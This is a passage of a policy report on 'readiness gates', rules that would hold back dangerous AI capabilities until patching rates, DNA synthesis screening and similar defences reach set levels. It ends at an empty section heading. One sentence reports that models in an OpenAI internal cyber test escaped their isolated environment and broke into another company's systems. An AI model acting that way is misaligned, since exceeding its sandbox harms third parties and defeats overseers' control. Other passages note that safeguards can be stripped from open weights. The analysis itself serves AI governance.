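# Tying the release of dangerous AI capabilities to measured progress in cyber and biological defence

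## What a readiness gate is

A readiness gate makes the public release of a dangerous AI capability depend on how well society could withstand an attack that used it. Most existing rules make release depend on the model itself or on the precautions of the company that built it. Some AI capabilities help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws helps owners fix them and intruders exploit them, and a model that designs genomes may speed up work on a vaccine or a pathogen.

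The choice became a practical one in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong record of finding software flaws, but did not release it to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the owners of important software repair it before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a status report from 22 May, said the programme had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Repair was slower. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects (software with public code, often maintained by volunteers), the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,094 were that serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had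 patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

These figures are Anthropic's own, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, distrusts them. He found the tiny number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Part of the gap between flaws found and flaws patched exists because the software industry customarily allows about 90 days for a repair, and most of that time had not yet passed. The percentage patched also depends on the total used. Anthropic's 75 of 530 comes to 14%, while the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 patches for 1,596 disclosed flaws, or 6%. But nobody in this dispute claims that flaws were patched as fast as they were found.

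Suppose a developer holds such a model. It could release the model at once. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* gives the main reason for doing so, which is that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed for as long as they lack the best tools, and attackers will not wait for them. The developer could instead set a release date, say 90 days away, which lets everyone plan but gives no assurance that maintainers will have caught up. Or it could release the model once maintainers have patched, say, 80% of the serious flaws reported to them more than 90 days earlier. Only this last option is a readiness gate. Anthropic did not adopt one. It withheld the model because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

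### The rule and its neighbours

A *readiness indicator* is a measured quantity that stands for how well society can defend itself against a given kind of attack. A *readiness gate* is a rule under which a developer may release a capability only when one or more readiness indicators have reached a set level. It applies to offence-relevant capabilities, meaning AI abilities that materially help an attacker, whatever their use to defenders. (The word "gate" has another sense nearby. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, a gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. That gate stands in the attacker's way, whereas a readiness gate stands in the developer's.)

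A readiness gate takes the form of an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes these as promises that "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if they are not. X is a *capability threshold*, a level of a model's own ability at which its developer promises stronger safeguards. A common example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Y is a safeguard requirement, which covers the developer's own protections, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, and guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

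A readiness gate keeps the "if" of an if-then commitment, a dangerous capability, but makes the "then" depend on defensive work outside the company, which changes who has a reason to act. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director Christopher Painter (2025) observed that if-then commitments lead companies to hire for safety and security, because missing safeguards could one day delay their next model. Under a readiness gate, the delay may come from a DNA supplier, a volunteer software maintainer or a health ministry, none of which loses a product launch if the release is blocked. The developer can pay for some of their work but cannot order them to do it.

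A calendar delay is simpler than any of these, since it depends only on time. A hypothetical case shows how the four rules differ. On 1 March a company finishes a model that can find software flaws and write working attacks on them. The model scores above the company's threshold for cyber ability. Outside testers have tried for a month to get past its misuse filters and failed. One rule requires a 90-day wait. Another requires owners of critical systems to install half of all serious patches within 14 days, which currently takes them 60 days.

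| Rule | What it depends on | Result on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model's own ability | The model needs stronger safeguards; no release date follows |
| Safeguard requirement | The developer's protections | Release now |
| Calendar delay | Days elapsed | Release on 30 May |
| Readiness gate | Defences outside the company | Hold until the 60 days fall to 14, whenever that is |

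The rules can also be combined. A threshold can determine which models are subject to a readiness gate, and a model with poor filters should not be released merely because patching has become fast.

Companies already combine safeguard requirements with calendar delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic set a safeguard requirement, pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (filters that detect harmful requests) improved. The company also adopted a calendar delay, a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither step depends on a measured change in anyone else's defences.

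Capability thresholds already take defences into account. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed that a capability should count as a tripwire only if it could do very great damage despite the countermeasures people would take once they saw it. For example, early incidents of fraud might push banks to spend more on detection, and the losses might then never become catastrophic. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, adds that cyber thresholds are hard to set because new flaws keep appearing and old ones get patched. These thresholds therefore include a forecast about defences, which a readiness gate replaces with a measurement that someone has to repeat.

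### What a gate can hold back

"Release" covers several steps, and a gate could stand at any of them.

A gate can apply as early as training. A company can postpone a training run, as Anthropic did when it moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to have the power to block training, internal deployment and commercial release. Postponement is easy to undo, but if nobody trains the model, defenders cannot use it to find and fix flaws, and the readiness indicator may rise more slowly as a result.

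Internal use comes next. A company can stop it within hours but cannot undo what the model has already done. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test, with no public involvement, had got out of their isolated environment and broken into systems of another company, Hugging Face.

*Staged access* means giving a capability first to vetted defenders and only later to the public. Project Glasswing worked this way. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the first 50, each after meeting security requirements. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. A vetted group that large begins to resemble the public. A developer can close a partner's account but can't take back what the partner has learned. People outside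 the vetted group may also gain access. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that at least one group had reached Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

When a company offers public access to a model through its own servers, it still holds the weights. It can tighten filters, ban users or reverse the release entirely by switching the model off. But it can't take back attacks that users have already written or answers the model has already given, which rivals can use to train imitations (a practice called distillation).

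Releasing the weights is the only step that cannot be undone. Anyone can copy an open-weight model and, as the Carnegie Endowment's primer points out, remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. It therefore seems reasonable to require a higher level of readiness for releasing weights than for access through servers, where a developer can at least stop further misuse. Staged access could begin well below either level, because its purpose is to raise the indicator.

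### Four candidates, and what their numbers leave out

Two of the candidate indicators concern biology and two concern software:

- The share of DNA synthesis orders screened is the fraction of orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA in which the supplier checks both the sequence for danger and the customer's identity.
- The share of critical software written in memory-safe languages is the fraction of important code in programming languages that rule out, by default, a large class of flaws in how programs use memory.
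- Time to patch is the time from a fix being available to its being installed.
- Stockpiles of medical countermeasures are reserves of vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment for use against a biological, chemical or radiological threat.

A high score on any of these can mislead, because a defence has two dimensions. *Coverage* is the share of orders, systems or people that the defence reaches. *Effectiveness* is the share of attacks that it stops where it is in place. If attacks fall at random, the share stopped is the product of the two:

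share stopped = coverage × effectiveness

With 90% coverage and 50% effectiveness, the defence stops 45% of attacks. A headline of "90% screened" would suggest twice that.

The defence stops fewer attacks if some attackers can avoid it. Suppose half of them know which suppliers or systems lack the defence and target those, while the rest still strike at random. The share of attacks stopped then falls from 45% to 22.5%. If all of them know, it falls to zero. Raising coverage from 90% to 100% would add only five percentage points to the share stopped if every attacker struck at random, but would raise it from zero to 50% if every attacker were informed. If attackers can avoid a defence, the last tenth of coverage may therefore add more protection than the first nine tenths, and a gate set at 90% would open before that last tenth was in place.

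An indicator can also measure an input to defence (money spent, patches issued, doses in a warehouse) or an outcome (break-ins prevented, infections avoided). Glasswing shows how many steps lie between the two. Someone finds a flaw, someone confirms it, a maintainer writes a patch, millions of users install it, and an attack that would have worked fails. The figure of ten thousand flaws comes from the start of that chain. Anthropic also noted that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. But a patch count can rise because software is being repaired faster or because there is more to repair, and it doesn't measure whether users install the patches.

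Where outcomes can be counted, they would be a better basis for a gate than inputs, partly because inputs are easier to inflate once a product launch depends on them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Counting outcomes is conceivable for ordinary cyberattacks but not for engineered pandemics, where the only direct evidence would be the disaster itself. A biological gate will therefore have to rely on inputs and on tests of how well they work.

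### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives a name to the idea of using the time before a capability spreads. She accepts that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society is not ready for them, but she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. Her reason is that, although the cost of building the world's best model keeps rising, the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments enforcing a ban on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, would therefore have to monitor a growing number of people, and the ban would become less effective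 over time.

The *adaptation buffer* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Toner calls it "a limited time window" in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include DNA synthesis screening, broad-spectrum antivirals, stocks of protective equipment, and help for the operators of critical infrastructure, though she says she is no expert in either field and offers them as a sketch. She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions, such as keeping frontier models private for months or years, can delay wide availability. Better forecasting can also let people start preparing earlier, once a capability is clearly coming. She wrote that, by that test, the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

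Toner describes a window that diffusion creates and that society ought to use. It is not a readiness gate, because nobody enforces it, no indicator has to reach any level, and it closes when the capability has spread, whether or not anyone has prepared. She also concedes that the window may be too short, because a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation far better at hacking, or critical infrastructure could turn out to be very hard to overhaul. Her argument concerns misuse by people, and she does not extend it to AI systems that escape human control.

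Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that any delay gives defenders time but does not by itself provide a plan for using it. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that a water utility or a hospital can run, and fund the delivery of those tools. A gate would add a stated level at which this work counts as sufficient, which their programme lacks, but governments would still have to do the work.

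A gate at one company also does not stop other developers from reaching the same capability. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months, and Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other developers would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. If patching or screening needs three years to reach the required level, the capability will probably be available elsewhere before the gate opens. Painter describes how early drafts of the if-then policies handled a similar problem. A developer that believed the danger already existed elsewhere, and that holding back would make it worse, could go ahead, but had to tell the authorities so and press for the state to intervene.

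## Proposals and release decisions that come closest to a readiness gate

Several researchers have proposed measuring how well society can defend itself and using the result when deciding how to release AI models. Separately, AI companies held back some of their strongest models in 2026. None of the proposals that come closest to a readiness gate sets a numerical threshold for society's defences, and neither Anthropic nor the Chinese developer Z.AI made a release wait until defences reached one. Some law or company policy elsewhere may contain such a threshold.

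### Adaptation as a reason to release in stages

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides ways of reducing AI risk into two groups. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI abilities exist or who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Adaptation takes the spread of an ability as given and reduces the resulting harm. The paper compares the two groups to cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate in climate policy.

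Their case for adaptation rests on the falling costs that Toner later described. By one estimate they cite, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions on developers also block useful work, since removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less helpful to students and vaccine researchers as well as to bioterrorists.

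Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps that lead to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm such as a break-in occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can address the last three steps by making harmful use harder, stopping attempts from succeeding, or limiting the wider damage.

The four candidate indicators apply to different points in this chain. Synthesis screening makes harmful use harder by keeping a material the attacker needs out of reach. Fast patching and memory-safe languages stop attempts from succeeding. Medical countermeasures mostly limit the damage once a pathogen is spreading, so a gate based on stockpiles alone would allow release even though an attack would probably still work.

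Bernardi and colleagues recommend that AI companies release frontier systems in stages, to give society more time to adapt. They also want society to measure whether each defence works, and then to expand, change or drop it. But they don't use that measurement to decide when a model may move to its next stage of release, and they name no level of defence that would be enough. A developer who made the next stage depend on the measurement would be using a readiness gate.

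### A scorecard for countries

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose what such a measurement might include. They sort indicators into three categories:

- *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a shortage of hospital beds.
- *Coping capacity* covers the resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it straight afterwards.
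- *Adaptive capacity* covers policies that reduce the risk over the medium to long term.

An assessor could fill in the indicators from questionnaires, expert opinion or statistics, and report the result as a score or a label such as "high readiness".

Gandhi and colleagues intended companies to use the framework before releasing a model. If a country could withstand cyberattacks well, a developer might give a model's hacking ability lower priority among the risks it manages. If the country's defences were weak, the developer might make the model refuse more requests. A poor score would therefore lead mainly to stronger safeguards or further testing, and the framework has no rule that such a score should stop a release.

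They tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected the data to be public. Their list includes three of the four candidate indicators and one similar to the fourth.

| Candidate indicator | Category | What the Australian trial found |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Adaptive capacity | No requirement to screen synthesised DNA before sale |
| Medical countermeasure stockpiles | Coping capacity | 61.1% for the health supply chain as a whole, 15th in the world; one study called the stockpiles "generally too small" |
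| Time to patch (listed as patch adoption rates) | Coping capacity | No entry |
| Memory-safe languages (nearest match: secure-by-design initiatives) | Adaptive capacity | Names of programmes, no figures |

None of these entries could serve as the measurement for a gate. The stockpile figure is part of a wider score, which a country could raise without buying any doses. For screening, the trial records whether a law exists, while a gate would need the share of orders that suppliers screen. The two can differ because suppliers may screen orders when no law requires it, or fail to when one does.

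The gaps were worst on the cyber side. Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index with useful figures for its components, and they struggled to get current information in many areas. They used the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute for the number of security professionals. That figure, 1.8 million, counts developers whether or not they know about security. Biology was easier because the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on epidemic preparedness, publishes its component scores. Gandhi and colleagues used the 2021 edition.

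They did not attempt an overall score. They could not say whether Australia was well enough defended, because they had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected comparable figures for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, and a country can rank highly when the general standard is low. Australia came second in the world in the health index's category for risky research and responsible science, with a score of 50%, although it had no requirement to screen synthesised DNA. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. In both cases, Australia would have passed a gate that required a top-ten or top-tier ranking.

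More data would solve only part of this problem. Complete figures for every country would show which ones are better defended, but setting a gate also requires knowing how much harm a given improvement prevents, such as how many more attacks would fail if suppliers screened 90% of orders instead of 70%. Gandhi and colleagues call for this kind of evidence, about how AI harms arise in practice and what reduces them, and they advise treating their framework as a preliminary input until that evidence exists.

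A high national score may be weak evidence that a worldwide release is safe. A developer may be able to limit access by country while a model runs on its own servers, but not once anyone can download the weights. Attackers can also look abroad for a supplier that does not screen. A gate would therefore need figures for the least protected places as well as for the developer's home country.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) extends the framework to companies. It examines how a company's decisions change a society's resilience, which the original framework treats as the background to those decisions. It focuses on AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. A company adds to vulnerability when its product spreads widely or becomes part of critical infrastructure, because more people then suffer if it fails.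 A company adds to coping capacity by giving customers tools to spot a failure quickly, and to adaptive capacity by limiting risky uses, testing for weaknesses and publishing what went wrong.

Simons and colleagues applied their indicators to Microsoft's public documents, which record what the company says it provides but don't show what its customers do when an agent fails. Even so, the approach is relevant to the weak incentives of outside defenders described earlier. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says the benefits of resilience are shared so widely that individual organisations tend to spend too little on it. A company score could give credit to a developer that pays for patching or screening, but it could not show when the defences were good enough.

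### Resilience as part of the release threshold

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, bring outside defences into the release decision itself. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its models. Four dimensions determine whether a release is acceptable:

- *Deployment environment* is the setting in which people run the model. With open weights, that can be any setting at all, and the developer cannot monitor it.
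- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. The actors range from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. They can also help one another, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for anyone to download.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without safeguards. For open weights, Tse and colleagues would measure the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by training it further.
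- *Societal resilience* is society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Their examples include AI-assisted detection of cyberattacks and mandatory checks on DNA orders.

The first three dimensions together set the exposure that a release creates, and the fourth sets how much exposure society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when

exposure from environment, threats and capability > what society can absorb

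The same model can therefore be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another. For example, a model that can write working attacks on newly disclosed software flaws might be above the threshold while owners take 60 days to install patches, and below it once they take 14. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to a readiness gate in its reasoning.

Tse and colleagues stop short of a gate because they recommend an overall judgement instead of a test for each dimension. They argue that the dimensions affect one another. A capability that is tolerable on a company's own servers may be intolerable in open weights, where users can remove the filters and cannot be banned. A model might narrowly pass four separate tests even though the combination was dangerous.

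With this flexibility, nobody can show that a judgement was wrong, because the framework gives no indicator for resilience and no unit for comparing it with capability. Two reviewers could look at the same model and the same hospitals, laboratories and software maintainers and reach opposite conclusions. A developer that wants to release would have an incentive to prefer the more optimistic conclusion. A minimum level for resilience would remove some of that freedom, but the developer could still use its judgement on the other dimensions once society had reached it.

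Resilience also plays little part in the instructions for acting on the threshold. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may release a green model's weights in full. They should release a yellow model only in stages or to approved users, with protective measures by both the developer and the platforms that host it. They should suspend release of a red model until a new evaluation. In describing the zones, Tse and colleagues do not specify what improvement in patching or screening would move a red model to yellow.

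The framework does not specify whose resilience should count. Tse and colleagues refer to the society that receives the model, but open weights reach every society at once, including those with the weakest defences. Open release can also improve resilience, because defenders can run the model on their own machines and adapt it to their needs, so withholding the weights until resilience rises could slow that rise. Tse and colleagues think the net effect of open release depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than the models' capabilities do, and faster than attackers gain access to them.

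They also warn that each release in a series may add only a little risk while the total grows large, so developers should periodically check whether the threshold is still right. A numerical gate, such as one that requires patching within 14 days, would need the same review, because a later model might write an attack within hours of a flaw's disclosure.

### What Z.AI and Anthropic waited for

Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing its usefulness to both attackers and defenders. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, including through its own servers, and published the full weights last. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, say the company released the weights only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete.

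This order puts the one irreversible step last, which gives the developer the most time to discover a problem. But the stated condition for publishing the weights concerned Z.AI's own evaluations and preparations. It did not require the security partners to repair any software during their early access, though they may have done so.

Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview lasted longer, and lifting them depended on better safeguards against misuse. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

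A readiness gate would probably have kept the model back for longer. By late May, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, far below the 80% in the hypothetical gate described earlier. But few of those flaws had passed the gate's 90-day mark, so there were few cases to measure. Such a gate needs a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage, because otherwise a handful of early repairs could open it.

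Anthropic continued to release models after June, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, new versions of its most advanced models, on 9 November. The pause in general releases later that month depended on much the same condition as the April restrictions, since Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to weaknesses in Anthropic's own safeguards.

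Companies have reason to prefer conditions of this kind because they can assign staff to their own filters, test them and decide when they are ready, but they cannot control when a hospital updates its software. Filters also protect people everywhere at once, even if their local hospital is slow to install patches. But filters do nothing against someone who uses another developer's model or stolen weights, and outside defences matter most in those cases.

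### Amodei's essays and the delay in training

Amodei made the broader case for slowing down in two essays. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

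On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build its successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely.

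His principle on pace comes closest to a readiness gate. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as wanting to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The rest of the proposal suggests that this means the safety and security of the model and its developer, though the phrase alone could also include the security of hospitals and power grids. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks in a model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), in their ability to monitor it and in their own security.

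The proposal would still let regulators take outside defences into account. They could block a release if they judged its risks unacceptable, and a careful regulator might well consider how quickly the likely victims could patch their systems. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Under such a law, a state could in principle add its own readiness gate. thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they were good enough. A state with a readiness gate would likewise have to settle who audits patching times and screening rates, and who decides whether they are good enough.

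When he published the essay, Amodei also announced the training delay described earlier, which postpones pretraining, the first and largest stage, by at least six weeks. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights, and that it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic itself will decide whether to extend it, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one.

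The work planned for those weeks is also internal. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, compared with the 75 serious flaws that outside maintainers had patched by late May. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's total may include many minor issues and covers a different period. But part of the difference is probably that Anthropic owns its systems and pays the people who repair them, while many of the outside maintainers are volunteers.

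Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help with research on its successors, but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei wants a law to extend the wait to perhaps 60 to 90 days. Even the longer wait would restrict only a company's internal use of a model, and the company could still release the model to the public.

Amodei calls a six-week pause substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week pause holds back as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have the year before, but it still gives software maintainers only six extra weeks to write patches. If maintainers are no further ahead in January, none of Anthropic's stated conditions would require it to wait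 longer.

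## Share of DNA synthesis orders screened

Synthesis screening already has a numerical target, unlike the general frameworks for measuring a society's resilience. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the American think tank IFP with staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal of having more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the benchtop machines that make it, screen both orders and customers by 2030.

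Screening attracts this attention because almost anyone who wants to build or redesign a dangerous virus needs made-to-order DNA, and the supplier can see from each order who the customer is and what they want. Sentinel's staff and their research partners compared more than 200 other points for stopping an attacker, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. The 80% target could be used in a readiness gate, but whether it should be depends on how well "80% screened" predicts that a dangerous order will fail.

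### From order to refusal

*Screening State of Play* (2024) draws on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the field to describe the usual screening procedure. The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a legitimate use for synthetic DNA. Software compares the requested sequence with *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the closest match is one of these, an employee reviews the order and asks the customer for an export licence or evidence of a proper purpose and safe facilities. The supplier then ships the order or refuses it.

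A laboratory that buys a benchtop machine can print DNA itself, and no supplier sees the sequences it prints unless the machine is built to check them.

Suppliers that screen orders can do very different amounts of work. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed to drop human review and check orders automatically against a preselected list, which they would keep updating. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, recount that this method was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and that its backers withdrew it within months. A count of orders screened would have treated both methods as equal. Customer checks also vary. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (2026), the main standards agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but should investigate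 whether the customer and the purpose are legitimate only when an order contains a sequence of concern. A sequence that the software misses therefore doesn't trigger the second check.

Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist, but checking customers costs more. A study that IFP cites put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. Gammack, who heads a synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible firms accept the expense and delay of screening but may lose orders to firms that skip it.

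### Screened as a share of what?

Suppose 100 suppliers fill a million orders a year. Five large suppliers screen their orders and fill 800,000 a year, averaging 2,000 bases (the letters of DNA). The other 95 fill 200,000 orders, averaging 500 bases, without screening them. The suppliers work in 20 countries, one of which requires screening. Laboratories also own 1,000 benchtop machines, none of which checks the DNA it prints.

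| What is counted | Share screened |
|---|---|
| Bases of DNA sold | 94% |
| Orders | 80% |
| Suppliers | 5% |
| Countries that require screening | 5% |
| Benchtop machines | 0% |

All five figures are correct. The first two are high because large companies dominate sales, but an attacker can buy from a small one, so the count of suppliers better reflects the attacker's options. Benchtop machines are a further problem for a gate based on orders. If laboratories switch from mail order to printing their own DNA, the share of orders screened can stay at 80% while a growing amount of DNA goes unchecked.

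The real figures differ in a similar way. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. The true share is probably higher, since a supplier may screen without advertising it. IFP counts only the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces of DNA. *India’s DNA synthesis landscape* (2026) counts every company that makes custom DNA or RNA, which puts the United States first with 111, ahead of China with 77 and India with 31.

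### Where the consortium's 80% comes from

ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, a press release of 19 November 2009, announced the founding of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. It says that the five founding companies represented approximately 80% of worldwide gene synthesis capacity. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, a trade-press version, adds "according to the companies". People often repeat the figure as the members' share of the market rather than of capacity.

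One day later, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) reported this as an 80% share of the synthetic DNA *market*. Market share can differ from share of capacity because a company may sell less than it could make. The original claim also left out short pieces of DNA, and Epstein and colleagues note that gene-length DNA made up only a small part of the market in 2006.

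In a later notice on SynBioBeta, the consortium said it had "grown to represent approximately 80%" of world capacity since 2009, but its founders had already claimed 80% at its launch. The market may have grown exactly as fast as the membership, but it seems at least as likely that people kept repeating the old number. No one outside the industry appears to have measured the share since 2009, so a gate should not rely on the 80% figure.

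### The law in late 2026

Neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union yet requires every supplier to screen every order.

According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department, the White House released a framework in April 2024 under which federal funding for life sciences would depend on buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* collected suppliers' own declarations that they followed the framework, with a warning that the centre had not verified them. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

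The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its requirements. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA or RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesis machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. NIST will also test suppliers by acting as an adversary. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

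It leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, includes further objections from American experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that manufacturers may offer to buy back old ones but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money for so much work in so little time.

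Funding rules can still affect foreign suppliers. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and was still in committee according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. The heads of several AI companies support compulsory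 screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The rule is easy for them to support because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost.

Britain has had official screening guidance since 2024, but compliance is voluntary. Its government has since called compulsory screening a priority. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require suppliers to screen orders and report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines to have built-in screening. It was still a proposal when Zakaria and colleagues wrote in June 2026.

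China matters at least as much, given its share of suppliers. IFP says leading Chinese companies have taken significant steps towards better biosecurity, but it names no Chinese law that requires screening, though one may exist. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their talks on AI, because customers could otherwise take their orders to a more permissive country. India, which has the third-largest number of companies, controls some exports of genetic material but does not require suppliers to screen domestic orders.

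### What happens when someone tests the suppliers

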